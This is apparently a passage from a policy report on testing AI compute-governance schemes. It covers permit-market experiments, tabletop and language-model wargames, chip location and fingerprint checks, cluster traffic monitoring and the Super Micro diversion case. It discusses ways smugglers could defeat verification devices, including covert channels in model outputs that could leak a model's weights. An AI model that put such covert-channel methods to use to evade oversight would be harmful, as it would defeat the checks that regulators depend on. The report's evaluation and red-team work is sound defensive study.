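A second series could let participants use more compute than they report, with a 25% or 50% chance of an audit. It should also vary the wording of the instructions, because telling participants that they run an AI company could change how honestly they report. Most permit experiments use neutral terms such as "coupons". Cason describes one in which some participants instead had to imagine managing a fossil-fuel power plant. The researchers had expected more of them to report honestly, but fewer did, and the effect was as large as that of halving the audit rate.

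Another rule worth varying is whether developers may save permits for later years. In an experiment that Cason and Gangadharan published in 2006, saving made prices steadier but increased false reporting, because a firm that hid its need for a permit could save that permit for later use. With compute, a developer could also use saved permits for one unusually large training run.

### What laboratory markets leave out

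A laboratory market tests how the rules work for values the experimenter invents, so it can't show what a real permit would cost. Most participants are students with about $25 at stake and, unlike companies, no legal department. Cason recommends using professionals more often. In the meantime, it seems reasonable to give more weight to failures than to successes. If undergraduates find a way to rig an auction within an hour, companies will probably find it too, and they may also find ways that undergraduates miss.

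Laboratory results can also contradict a model. In *Expanding the Toolkit*, Burtraw, Holt and colleagues (2017) used a simulation and laboratory experiments to study a proposal for RGGI to withhold some permits from sale when prices were low. The simulation suggested that firms might save more permits for later, while the experiments suggested they might save fewer. The team described the results as mixed and somewhat unpredictable. If the team had used only one method, it could have given the states a confident answer that the other method would have contradicted.

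### Tabletop exercises

A laboratory market needs rules precise enough to program, but many compute schemes depend on officials and compliance staff to notice something, interpret it and decide whose job it is to act. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) distinguishes games with a fixed list of moves from open-ended games, in which players describe what they would do and a moderator decides what follows. Most tabletop exercises are open-ended, which makes them suitable for testing a draft rule, because people who want to get around it won't limit themselves to the moves its drafters thought of.

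The organiser has to set the roles, the information and the events. For the November 2026 rule on remote access, the roles might be a licensing officer and an enforcement officer at BIS, a chip seller's compliance manager, a data-centre operator in Malaysia, a Malaysian trade official and a Chinese company that wants more compute than the rule allows. As far as possible, people should play their own jobs, and someone competitive should play the Chinese company.

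Each player gets a private brief containing only what the person they are playing would know in reality. If everyone can see the whole situation, the exercise will make the rule look much easier to enforce than it is.

The organiser writes the events in advance and ties each one to a claim that it could refute. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, are a useful source of events, because they pair ways of detecting secret AI development with ways of evading them, such as shell companies and older chips. They compiled their list from the literature and informal interviews, so it contains plausible ideas rather than a record of what evaders have done. A six-month scenario might include these events:

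| Month | Event | Who knows at first | Claim at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A new company with hidden owners rents 4 million TPP | The data-centre operator knows the customer but not its owners | Screening finds out who owns a customer |
| 3 | A Chinese company buys an existing customer after the chips have arrived | The customer | Someone applies for authorisation when the use changes |
| 4 | Three sites each rent 5 million TPP to related customers | Each site knows only its own share | BIS can tell when sites share workloads and count as one |
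| 6 | An employee reports the arrangement | The enforcement officer | BIS acts before the customers move elsewhere |

A note-taker records who noticed each event, how many simulated weeks that took, what information was missing and whether anyone had the authority to act. Afterwards, the organiser asks the person who played the Chinese company what they tried and what they decided not to try.

Exercises can also have a diplomatic use. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that listed exercises among the measures that could reduce misunderstandings between states. For a rule that depends on Malaysian cooperation, an afternoon exercise with Malaysian officials might be worthwhile even if it revealed no loopholes.

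### Why one session gives no probabilities

If BIS fails to spot the shell company in month 1, reporting that the rule "failed in the exercise" could wrongly suggest that the exercise measured how often the rule would fail. With one failure in one session, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Even five sessions without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 45%.

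Running more sessions would narrow these ranges, but the resulting rate would still depend partly on the script. The organiser decided that a shell company would appear and how well it would hide, and the moderator decided whether the screening worked. Players also follow one another's lead, so a session with ten people provides only one observation.

A session produces a list of possible failures, some of which other people can check without running another session. If no participant could say who must apply for authorisation in month 3, a lawyer can check whether the rule specifies this. If the operator in the exercise had no way to learn that a customer had changed owners, officials can ask real operators whether they have one. But only a pilot could show how quickly BIS would respond to a tip.

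An exercise that finds no flaws in a rule is the hardest to interpret. The rule may be sound, the events in the exercise may have been too easy, or the players may have been too polite to break the rule in front of the officials who wrote it.

### Language models as players

Hogan and Brennen built a system called Snow Globe, in which language models can play every role in an open-ended game. Each player is a model with a short persona. In every round, the system gives the players an account of what has happened so far, and they respond with their plans. Another model, acting as moderator, combines these plans into a story of what happens next and is instructed to include unexpected consequences. People can take any role.

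Simulated exercises are attractive because they are fast. In one example, an existing tabletop exercise about an AI incident takes a small group 20 minutes or more, while the simulated version took less than a minute on a consumer graphics chip.

In their other example, the leaders of two invented countries dispute a province. Hogan and Brennen gave each leader either a "dove" or a "hawk" persona and ran each combination 20 times. Armed conflict broke out in one run with two doves, four with a dove and a hawk, and 14 with two hawks. They warn against putting much trust in the raw probabilities but see the pattern as evidence that personas affect the outcome. An earlier study, in which a model made 21 yes-or-no decisions presented in menus, had reached the opposite conclusion, that language models are inadequate at taking players' backgrounds into account.

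The pattern in Snow Globe is weaker evidence than it looks. The difference between one conflict and four could easily be chance, although the jump to 14 could not. The personas also nearly determine the result, since the doves are told to avoid war "at all costs" and the hawks to pursue their goals even if it means starting one. The runs show that the model followed its instructions, but only a comparison with human players could begin to show whether real leaders with those attitudes would fight 70% of the time.

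Language models have improved greatly since 2024, and a current model would no doubt write more plausible moves. Those moves may still differ from the ones a tired compliance manager would make, so an evaluator has to compare the two for each model and each kind of decision.

### Why more runs do not remove bias

Suppose 30% of real compliance managers would approve a suspicious customer, but a language model playing the manager approves the same customer only 10% of the time, perhaps because it reads every document carefully.

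| Simulated runs | Typical estimate | 95% margin from chance | Distance from the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | ±13 points | 20 points |
| 2,000 | 10% | ±1.3 points | 20 points |

Increasing the number of runs a hundredfold cuts the margin of error to a tenth but leaves the estimate just as wrong. The larger simulation is worse in one respect, because a reader who sees "10%, plus or minus 1.3 points" will think they can rule out 30%.

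Using several personas doesn't necessarily help, because one model playing ten managers may make the same mistake in all ten roles. If the same model also moderates, it may judge its own unrealistic moves successful.

An evaluator can measure the bias by giving the same case to people. If 12 of 40 real managers approve the customer, the human rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The evaluator then knows that the model is too strict, but an estimate corrected with these 40 answers is about as uncertain as the human rate alone, so the 2,000 simulated runs add almost no precision.

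Bias matters much less when the aim is to find loopholes. If one simulated company in 500 splits its customers between sites in a way the rule doesn't cover, a lawyer can confirm the gap by reading the rule, regardless of how it was found. Hogan and Brennen report that the moderator sometimes invented plans the players had never made, so someone does have to check.

### Choosing among the three

A laboratory market is the best of the three methods for testing claims about prices, trading or honest reporting, provided the rules are definite enough to program, because participants lose money when they choose badly. A tabletop exercise will usually reveal more when the claim depends on who knows what and who has the authority to act. Language models are useful as simulated players for finding loopholes and for rehearsing a script before officials spend a day on it. Evaluators should not rely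 on percentages from these simulations unless people have played the same case.

For a compute-permit scheme, a sensible order would be to have language models look for loopholes in the draft for a day or two, fix the ones lawyers confirm, and then hold two or three tabletop sessions on auditing and enforcement. The laboratory market should come last, because its sessions would have to be rerun after every change to the trading rules. If there is money for only one of these methods, the evaluator should pick the one that can test the most doubtful link in the chain of claims.

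## Testing devices on the bench and against attack

If a scheme relies on a device, evaluators should first measure the device's accuracy in a bench test, where everyone cooperates, and then have a red team try to defeat it. Most of the results published so far for locating and identifying AI chips come from bench tests.

### How delay-based location works

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
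2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server measures the round trip and subtracts the time the chip needs for signing.
4. Half of the remaining time, multiplied by the speed of the signal, gives the greatest possible distance to the chip.
5. Other servers do the same, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where all their circles overlap.

The random number keeps the owner from preparing a reply in advance, and the signature identifies the chip that replied.

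Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 1 millisecond puts the chip within 100 km. But some radio and laser links carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. The limit must assume that speed to hold for any link the owner might use. This raises the radius to 150 km and more than doubles the area where the chip could be.

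A prompt reply shows that a chip is near the server, but a slow one could come from a distant chip or a congested network. A chip therefore can't prove by timing alone that it is far from a prohibited country. A rule has to require each chip to prove that it is near an approved server, and treat failure as a reason to investigate.

### What the location measurements found

The June 2026 study *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* located rented chips without privileged access to the machines. The 3,168 km circle mentioned earlier came from its first run, in which 30 of 48 vantage points gave usable timings for a machine in Sofia. The researchers count 11 decoy locations in that run, but their table lists only ten. They wrongly accepted one of those ten, Reykjavik.

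Later runs used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of internet measurement probes, and did much better. The study's distances assume the speed of light in fibre, so the table also gives the radius at the speed of light in a vacuum.

| Machine | Vantage points | Radius at fibre speed | Radius at vacuum speed | Decoys rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | about 4,750 km | 9 of 11 |
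| Nvidia B200 | 169 | 79 km | 118 km | 11 of 11 |
| Nvidia V100 | 167 | 298 km | 447 km | 11 of 11 |

A single probe, with a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, set the 79 km radius. The V100 had almost as many vantage points, but the nearest reliable one was farther away. A regulator therefore needs servers close to the data centres it wants to check, and adding distant ones will help much less. (The RIPE Atlas runs also measured in the opposite direction from the first run and may have used a different machine, so the denser network may not explain the whole improvement.)

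The 11 decoys rejected in the first run were easy to rule out, because the machine was in Europe and the decoys were cities such as Sydney and Tokyo. Also, nobody moved a chip or interfered with its replies. A harder test would use locations just across a border. For example, a circle of 118 km around a server in Singapore includes part of southern Malaysia. Engineers could place chips at surveyed sites on both sides of such a border and hide the sites from the people who analyse the timings.

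One of the 169 probes reported an impossibly short round trip, which the researchers took as a sign that the probe's registered position was wrong. They discarded the reading because it contradicted the others. If they had required all the circles to overlap, that one error would have made an honest machine fail. In enforcement, however, discarding contradictory readings after the test could also hide a violation. Surveying the servers' positions beforehand would be safer.

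### Recognising the chip that answers

Timing a reply locates the device that sent it, but if an owner with physical access extracts a chip's secret key, another device could reply in the chip's place. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by its tiny manufacturing differences.

One experiment used 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips and a program that makes the processing units inside a chip race one another. The order in which the units finish differs from chip to chip and serves as the chip's fingerprint. A number called a seed changes the race, so an owner can't store an old answer and send it again. Ten runs with each of two seeds on every chip produced 480 fingerprints.

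For each chip and seed, Tee and Happel registered eight of the ten runs and used the other two as tests. They matched each test run to the most similar registered run, then repeated the process with other splits of the data. Matching a single test run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Using the better match from two test runs raised the accuracy to 100% (98.5% to 100%).

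That interval is probably too narrow for predicting how the method would do on other chips, because all the runs came from the same 24. If we count each chip as one observation, 24 successes out of 24 rule out only accuracies below about 86%.

The 1.2% is also not a false-alarm rate, because the method always picks the closest registered chip and so would match even an unregistered chip to a registered one. A regulator would need a cut-off for how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match, and would need to know how often the right chip fails and how often a wrong one passes. Engineers could register 1,000 chips, set the cut-off using half of them, and measure both error rates on the other half mixed with 500 unregistered chips.

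Combining the fingerprint with a location check is harder still, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who could run the program 1% faster than the regulator expects would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 4,350 km if signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Tee and Happel recognise the general problem and expect solving it to take several rounds of red-teaming. A regulator could instead time a quick signed reply and use the fingerprint only for identification, but the timing would then depend again on the key that the fingerprint was meant to replace.

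*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* also reports 100% accuracy for a different kind of fingerprint, but it compared two different products with different numbers of processing units, which are much easier to tell apart than two H200s. Its more useful result is that one chip's fingerprint barely changed during six hours at full load. Tee and Happel still list as open questions whether fingerprints stay stable over a chip's lifetime, after transport and at different temperatures.

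### Recording a cluster's traffic

A location check doesn't show a regulator what a chip is doing. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that would monitor every data link into and out of a cluster. It turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes, and sends only the hashes to the inspecting party.

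The inspecting party can later choose a hash and demand the data it was computed from. A secure facility then reruns the work the operator declared to check whether it produces the same traffic. The device also rewrites details of the traffic, including its timing, that an operator could use to send hidden messages.

This is still a design, and the team acknowledges that it needs empirical validation. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. The team's deliberately high estimate is that a cluster of 100,000 chips could send out 40 gigabytes per second, or about 320,000 megabits. The simulation was roughly 8,000 times too slow for that, though purpose-built hardware would be much faster.

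Some of the parts already exist. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* points to the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which records its network traffic with 60 commercial devices. Another research team turned a programmable network switch into a device that removes hidden messages. According to Cankaya and colleagues, it handles 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require a version with its logic fixed in hardware, which nobody has built yet.

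The complete device would still leave some ways to leak data. In the team's worst case, tiny variations in AI models' answers could carry 40 megabits per second of hidden data out of a cluster of 200,000 chips, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day, so testers should start with the models' answers.

The team believes a small demonstration would need only one AI server, one recording device and one checking server, and would cost about as much as a few engineers for a few months. Testers could use it to measure how often honest work fails to produce the same hash when rerun. That rate matters because Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of workloads a day. If one in 10,000 honest workloads failed to match, a million checks a day would produce 100 false alarms.

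### Sealing the hardware

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish two kinds of protective enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, which is enough if the aim is to verify what a chip has done. A tamper-responsive one permanently disables the chip before an attacker can get around its controls, which is necessary if the owner is making promises about future use.

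The paper is a design study that lists a tamper-evident enclosure as future work. One of its goals is for false positives to be rare. They would need to be especially rare with a tamper-responsive enclosure, because a false alarm destroys a working chip.

Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data-centre chips in which operators had to replace about 0.45% a year, equivalent to 450 chips in a fleet of 100,000. If enclosures wrongly disabled another 0.1% a year, the owner would lose 100 more. To show with 95% confidence that the false-trigger rate is below 0.1% a year, engineers would need about 3,000 chip-years without a false trigger, such as 3,000 enclosures running for a year. Heat, vibration and humidity tests can shorten the testing, but only if they reproduce the conditions that cause false triggers in real use.

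A tamper-evident enclosure also depends on inspectors noticing the tampering. A fair test would mix 50 enclosures that skilled testers have opened and resealed with 150 untouched ones, and ask inspectors to sort them without knowing how many are in each group. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that a highly capable adversary hasn't tampered with hardware, and therefore assumes cameras, sensors or guards in addition to seals.

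| Device | What people have built | What is still a design or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Delay-based location | An early H100 prototype and measurements of rented chips | Published results against owners who try to deceive it |
| Chip fingerprint | A program tested on 24 H200s | Recognition among thousands of chips, and resistance to imitation |
| Traffic recorder | Commercial recording devices, a switch that removes hidden messages, and a slow simulation | The complete device |
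| Sealed enclosure | Tamper-indicating camera housings for nuclear inspections | Petrie and Aarne's enclosure for AI chips |

### Why most alarms can be false

A device that looks accurate on the bench can still raise more alarms than the agency using it can investigate. Suppose a regulator checks a million chips, of which smugglers have diverted 1,000, or 0.1%. The check flags 95% of diverted chips and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 950 real alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only 8.7% of the 10,940 alarms are real. At two hours per alarm, one person would need more than 12 years to investigate them all.

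| Change to the example | Real alarms | All alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 10,940 | 8.7% |
| Detection rises to 99% | 990 | 10,980 | 9.0% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 950 | 1,949 | 49% |
| Smugglers have diverted 1% of chips | 9,500 | 19,400 | 49% |

Reducing false alarms greatly increases the share of alarms that are real, while improving detection barely changes it. The share also depends on how common diversion is, which nobody knows, so an agency should work out its caseload for several diversion rates before it buys anything.

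A second check can remove most of the false alarms if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If the agency rechecks all 10,940 flagged chips with an independent and equally accurate method, about 1,000 alarms remain, and 90% of them are real. However, the second check misses about 48 of the diverted chips that the first one found.

Repeating the timing check the next day wouldn't achieve this, because a chip on a poor network would probably fail again. If half of the false alarms have a lasting cause like this, about 5,950 alarms remain after the second check, and only 15% of them are real. Avellar and Grunewald suggest following up timing alarms with video or on-site inspections, which are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

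All of this requires a measured false-alarm rate, and the location study had too few runs to provide one. All three were consistent with the machines' true locations, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 63%.

False alarms also let violators who get caught blame a malfunction, but Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as cheating. He recommends testing to learn which faults are typical and what causes them. The parties would also agree in advance on an investigation procedure that attributes each alarm to either error or malice.

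### The Super Micro case

Following up an alarm helps only if inspectors can tell real equipment from fake. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro over the dummy servers mentioned earlier. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. The indictment alleges that at least $510 million of them went to China in a few weeks of 2025 alone.

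The men allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's own compliance team during an audit in August 2025. They then allegedly reused some of them for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. False documents supported the story that the buyer was keeping the servers.

The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one of the three, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. The charges against the other two remain allegations. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, pleaded not guilty and was due to go on trial on 2 November 2026, and that the third man is a fugitive. Prosecutors did not charge the company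 itself.

Even a perfectly accurate location device might not have exposed the scheme, because the servers were supposedly in storage and nobody expects a stored server to answer a signal. A rule could close this gap by limiting how long chips may stay in storage, or by letting inspectors require that some be switched on.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and a signed reply from a running chip as confirmation. Switching on one server is enough to detect the deception if every server in a warehouse is a dummy, but if only 5% are dummies, inspectors need to check 59 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The inspectors have to choose the servers at random themselves, because a dishonest host would lead them to the real ones.

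The case also shows why a test has to cover the people who approve sales. Liaw sat on the company's board, and prosecutors say the defendants gave its compliance staff false records. An evaluator could give such staff 100 orders, ten of them with forged papers, and have a senior manager press for quick approval of some of the forged orders. Another team could set up a warehouse with replicas for government inspectors. The agency and the company's lawyers would have to agree on the tests' limits beforehand, but the staff being tested shouldn't know which cases are fake.

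### Setting up a red-team test

The red team should be independent of the device's maker, which shouldn't choose the testers, approve their methods or be able to suppress the result. Paying a bonus for every successful attack also helps, because testers on a fixed fee earn the same if they give up early.

The $3.2 million budget suggested earlier for testers who stand in for smugglers may be too low. The same 2% share of the $510 million in the Super Micro indictment is about $10 million. A regulator might use tiers such as these:

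| Adversary | Budget | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reseller | $50,000 | Two chips and public documents | 1 month |
| Smuggling ring | $10 million | 100 chips, a server room and a helper inside the seller | 6 months |
| State | $100 million | Design files, a chip laboratory and replicas of the whole system | 2 years |

Few regulators could pay for the state tier. They can make up for some of the missing money by getting testers access to the design files, which saves months of working out how the device functions.

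As with the pass mark, everyone should agree beforehand on what counts as a successful attack. For a location device, the attack should have to make a chip appear to be in the wrong country for 30 days without raising an alarm. Secrecy matters because a party to an agreement wants to cheat secretly, as Cankaya argues, and a single detection may be enough to deter it. Evaluators should measure the chance of detection over the whole period rather than calculate it from a single check. A 5% chance of exposing a cheater at each monthly check would add up to 71% over two years if the checks were independent, but an attack that gets past one check will often get past the next in the same way.

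When an attack succeeds, the testers should tell the maker and the regulator privately and agree on a deadline for repairs, such as 90 days. They can then publish what resources they had, what they achieved and whether the repair worked, so that buyers and lawmakers don't have to rely on the maker's word. The method should stay confidential, because some owners will still be using the unrepaired version.

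After the repair, the original team should repeat its attack, and a new team should look for other attacks, since a repair can introduce new weaknesses. A result applies only to the version tested. If the maker changes the device's software every month, the regulator will need a rule for deciding which changes are large enough to require another test.

### What 30 failed attacks prove

Suppose 30 attacks on a device all fail. If each attack has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is 9.5%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only success rates above 9.5%.

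| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A success rate of 9.5% may be too high if many people are trying. If 20 smuggling rings each had that chance, there would be an 86% chance that at least one would succeed. One success in the 30 attempts would raise the limit to about 15%, before any repair.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are comparable. Thirty attempts by one team using the same idea provide little more evidence than one attempt, and ten attacks by students provide almost no evidence of how professionals would do. Attempts against different versions of the device shouldn't go into the same total either.

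Even with 30 good attempts, the 9.5% limit wouldn't apply to a determined state. Suppose there are 30 possible ways to attack a device and only one works. A tester who picks a method at random has a one in 30 chance of success, and there is a 36% chance that 30 such testers would all fail. A state can try every method in secret on its own copies of the device until it finds the one that works, so its first real attack will almost certainly succeed.

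Cankaya accepts that attackers can rehearse in this way but thinks they would still find it hard to succeed, because each attack would have to get past every layer of defence at once. This is a good reason to combine devices with inspections and guards, but the results of the 30 tests still don't give the probability that a state would succeed. For that tier, the red team should report what money, time and access it had and how far it got, so that readers can judge how much more a state could bring to an attack.

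## Running a pilot with real chips, firms and agencies

A pilot puts a device, or the duty that goes with it, into ordinary use for a limited time, where networks fail for mundane reasons and compliance staff have other work to do. A red team, by contrast, attacks the device for a few months under conditions the organisers have arranged. A pilot is the only test before adoption that shows how an agency and the firms it regulates would cope with a scheme together. Pilots are also slow and expensive, and a badly designed one can run for a year without changing anyone's opinion.

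### Planning a pilot

If BIS wants to pilot monthly location checks on advanced chips in South-East Asia, it should start with one question about the least certain claim the scheme relies on. Whether staff can close 90% of alarms within 30 days is a better question than whether the chips can respond to checks, because Nvidia's software already covers more than 100,000 of them. Transformer reports that in July 2025 industry groups asked for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before Congress legislated. That would be narrower than such a pilot, because it could examine every chip and server without involving an investigator.

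BIS then has to choose the sites. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting a related scheme in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Under that scheme, BIS would pick chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Using only a few places saves money, because each office needs secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica. High-risk sites also give a pilot more to find, but their alarm rates won't apply to lower-risk countries such as Norway. Adding ten ordinary sites elsewhere would give BIS some idea of how much the rates differ.

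Participation can be voluntary or compulsory. Volunteers are easier to recruit and require no new legal powers, but smugglers will not be among them. Nvidia uses an approach in between. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers in the region must enrol in the company's monitoring programme to become official partners, which gives them preferred access to chips. That attracts companies that plan to stay in business, but probably not a shell company set up to resell one shipment. If BIS invites 100 operators and 40 refuse, it should inspect some of the 40 by other means, because problems are most likely among them.

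The comparison group consists of sites that keep the existing checks. Without this group, BIS would credit the pilot with any changes during the year that had other causes.

How long a pilot should run depends on the slowest event that matters. If checks are monthly and staff have 30 days to close an alarm, a three-month pilot would include only three checks and would end before staff had dealt with any alarms from the last one. Staff also tend to try harder at first. A year is more realistic, and it gives some customers time to change owners.

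Diversion is too rare for a pilot to measure the scheme's effect on it directly. If 2% of data centres diverted chips in a year and the checks halved that rate, BIS would need about 2,300 data centres in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It will have to measure outcomes earlier in the process instead, such as the share of chips that respond, the share of planted violations that staff find, the days staff take to resolve an alarm, and the hours that honest operators spend on the scheme.

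Like a red team, the evaluator should be independent of both the seller and the agency. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation in two countries, by saying Nvidia had counted all its chips there. (Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.) The count may well be right, but Nvidia has a stake in the result. Avellar and Grunewald discuss having BIS accredit private auditors. BIS should also assign them, so that exporters can't choose their own.

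The last choice is when to stop. BIS might end the pilot early if the software interrupts more than 0.5% of participating machines or leaks customers' data. BIS should not stop early because the results look good. If it tested the results every month at the usual 5% significance level and stopped at the first favourable result, it would have roughly a one-in-five chance of declaring success within a year even if the scheme did nothing.

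### Assigning firms by lottery

Random assignment uses a lottery to decide which participants get the new scheme. The two groups then differ only by chance, whereas if firms could choose, the careful ones would probably sign up first.

The lottery should assign whole firms or sites, because two compliance officers in the same office will share what they learn. This makes the effective sample smaller than it looks. Suppose 40 cloud providers take part in a trial of stricter customer checks, 20 using the new procedure and 20 the old. Each receives ten applications from invented customers with hidden Chinese owners. The old procedure catches 40% of these applications and the new one 60%.

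Each group has handled 200 applications, but results from the same provider have a correlation of 0.2, so the 200 applications provide only as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 71, independent ones. The difference between the groups is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of 16 points rather than the 10 it would be if all the applications were independent.

| Design | Chance of detecting a true 20-point difference |
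|---|---|
| 40 providers, 10 applications each | 68% |
| 40 providers, 20 applications each | 75% |
| 80 providers, 10 applications each | 93% |

Recruiting more providers therefore helps much more than sending more applications to the same ones.

Another problem is that real customers turned away by one provider can go to another. Suppose 100 barred companies rent chips, 50 from providers with stricter checks and 50 from a comparison group. The stricter checks drive out 20, which all move to the comparison group. The evaluator then finds 30 barred customers in one group and 70 in the other, and reports a reduction of 57%, even though all 100 are still renting. Assigning the stricter checks by country rather than by provider would reduce this movement, but it would leave very few countries to compare. It may be better to track where the rejected customers go.

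### Introducing a scheme in stages

Even if a law will eventually apply to everyone, officials can introduce it in stages and draw lots for the order. For example, ten sites might start in January, ten in April, ten in July and ten in October. In May, the evaluator can compare the 20 sites that have started with the 20 that haven't.

The events of November 2026 show why the order matters. Within a few weeks, the remote-access rule took effect, Nvidia announced compulsory monitoring for foreign cloud providers and, according to Tom's Hardware, the company stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. If diversion through those countries falls in 2027, researchers won't be able to tell which of the three changes caused it by comparing diversion before and after. Having fewer new chips to divert might explain the whole fall.

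Nvidia could still use its own requirement as a test, since it has not said when the requirement starts (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). Bringing in the providers in random order over a year would cost the company very little and give it a comparison group for each stage. Some risky providers would go unmonitored for longer, so Nvidia might reasonably start with the few that worry it most and randomize the order of the rest.

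### Planting violations

Nobody knows how many real violations a check has missed, so testers can plant violations, with the authorities' knowledge, as seeded test cases. Because the evaluator knows how many were planted, they can count how many the check misses.

To test a location check, engineers could move 20 enrolled chips from Malaysia to Singapore without telling the people who read the alarms. To test an inspection, they could use the replica servers suggested earlier. The evaluator keeps a sealed list of the test cases, and each tester carries a letter from the agency in case somebody calls the police. The chips must stay in countries where they are legally allowed, and nobody should deliver anything to a company that is actually barred.

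Planted violations also help to estimate how many real ones there are. If inspectors find 12 of 20 planted replicas (60%) and six real violations during the same visits, there were probably about ten real violations in total. But 12 out of 20 is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 36% to 81%, which puts the real total between 7 and 17, even before allowing for chance in the number of real violations found. The estimate also assumes that smugglers hide things no better than the testers do, so it is more likely to be too low than too high.

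The three designs suit different checks:

| | Lottery between firms or sites | Introduction in stages | Planted violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Useful, if the evaluator follows rejected customers | Useful when a law will cover everyone | The best measure of detection |
| Location checks | Useful for costs and response rates | A natural fit for a software update | Needed to measure accuracy near borders |
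| Inspections | The best way to estimate how common violations are | Less useful, since inspectors can't visit every site anyway | Needed to find out whether inspectors recognise replicas |

BIS could choose half of the sites it inspects by lottery and half by its usual judgement. If it found violations at 2% of the sites chosen by lottery and 10% of those chosen by judgement, it would know that its judgement was useful, and the 2% would be an unbiased estimate of the overall rate.

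### How many chips, and how many sites

The formula for failed attacks also gives the sample size for an inspection. If smugglers have diverted 1% of the chips on a register, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips include none of the diverted ones is 0.99ⁿ. An inspector therefore needs to check 299 chips for a 95% chance of including at least one diverted chip. At a diversion rate of 0.1%, the inspector needs to check about 3,000.

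The check may miss a diverted chip even when the sample includes one. If it catches only 80% of the diverted chips it examines, the required sample rises from 300 chips to 373.

The calculation also assumes that the inspector samples from all the chips on the register, wherever they are. Checking many chips at a few sites would reduce travel but could miss smuggled chips, because smugglers move them in batches. Grunewald told Transformer that a batch can range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

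Suppose the register lists 100,000 chips, 500 at each of 200 sites, and 1,000 of them are missing. The table compares two ways of checking 300 chips, giving the percentage chance that each includes at least one missing chip.

| Where the missing chips should be | 30 chips at each of 10 sites | 2 chips at each of 150 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 5 at every site | 96% | 95% |
| 50 at each of 20 sites | 64% | 95% |
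| All 500 at each of 2 sites | 10% | 94% |

The two plans check the same number of chips, but if two sites have lost all their chips, the cheaper plan will probably visit neither. BIS can't currently visit 150 sites, which is a good argument for remote methods. An inspector could ask each site for live video of two chips, chosen at random by serial number, then travel only to sites that fail or refuse. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a dishonest site could fake the video with AI, so the inspector should give unexpected instructions during the call, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack.

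The register may be the hardest part. It has to come from records of what sellers shipped, because a list of the chips that answer signals leaves out the ones smugglers have taken. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS's records show how many chips a company has bought over time rather than how many it has now, and most companies don't have to keep an inventory for BIS. Many chips also pass through small resellers around the world. A pilot could usefully spend its first few months finding out whether anyone can compile an accurate list for one country.

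### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The largest deployment so far is of software that Nvidia introduced in 2025 as an opt-in way for customers to monitor their own chips. Nvidia made it generally available in May 2026. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, a requirement announced on 30 November 2026 makes the software mandatory for "neocloud" providers outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips.

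A small program on each server reads data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia says the service also uses attestation to check each chip's integrity daily or on demand, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The older Hopper chips, which include the H100, can report their data but can't prove their identity through the service. The figure of 100,000 chips doesn't show how many can prove their identity this way.

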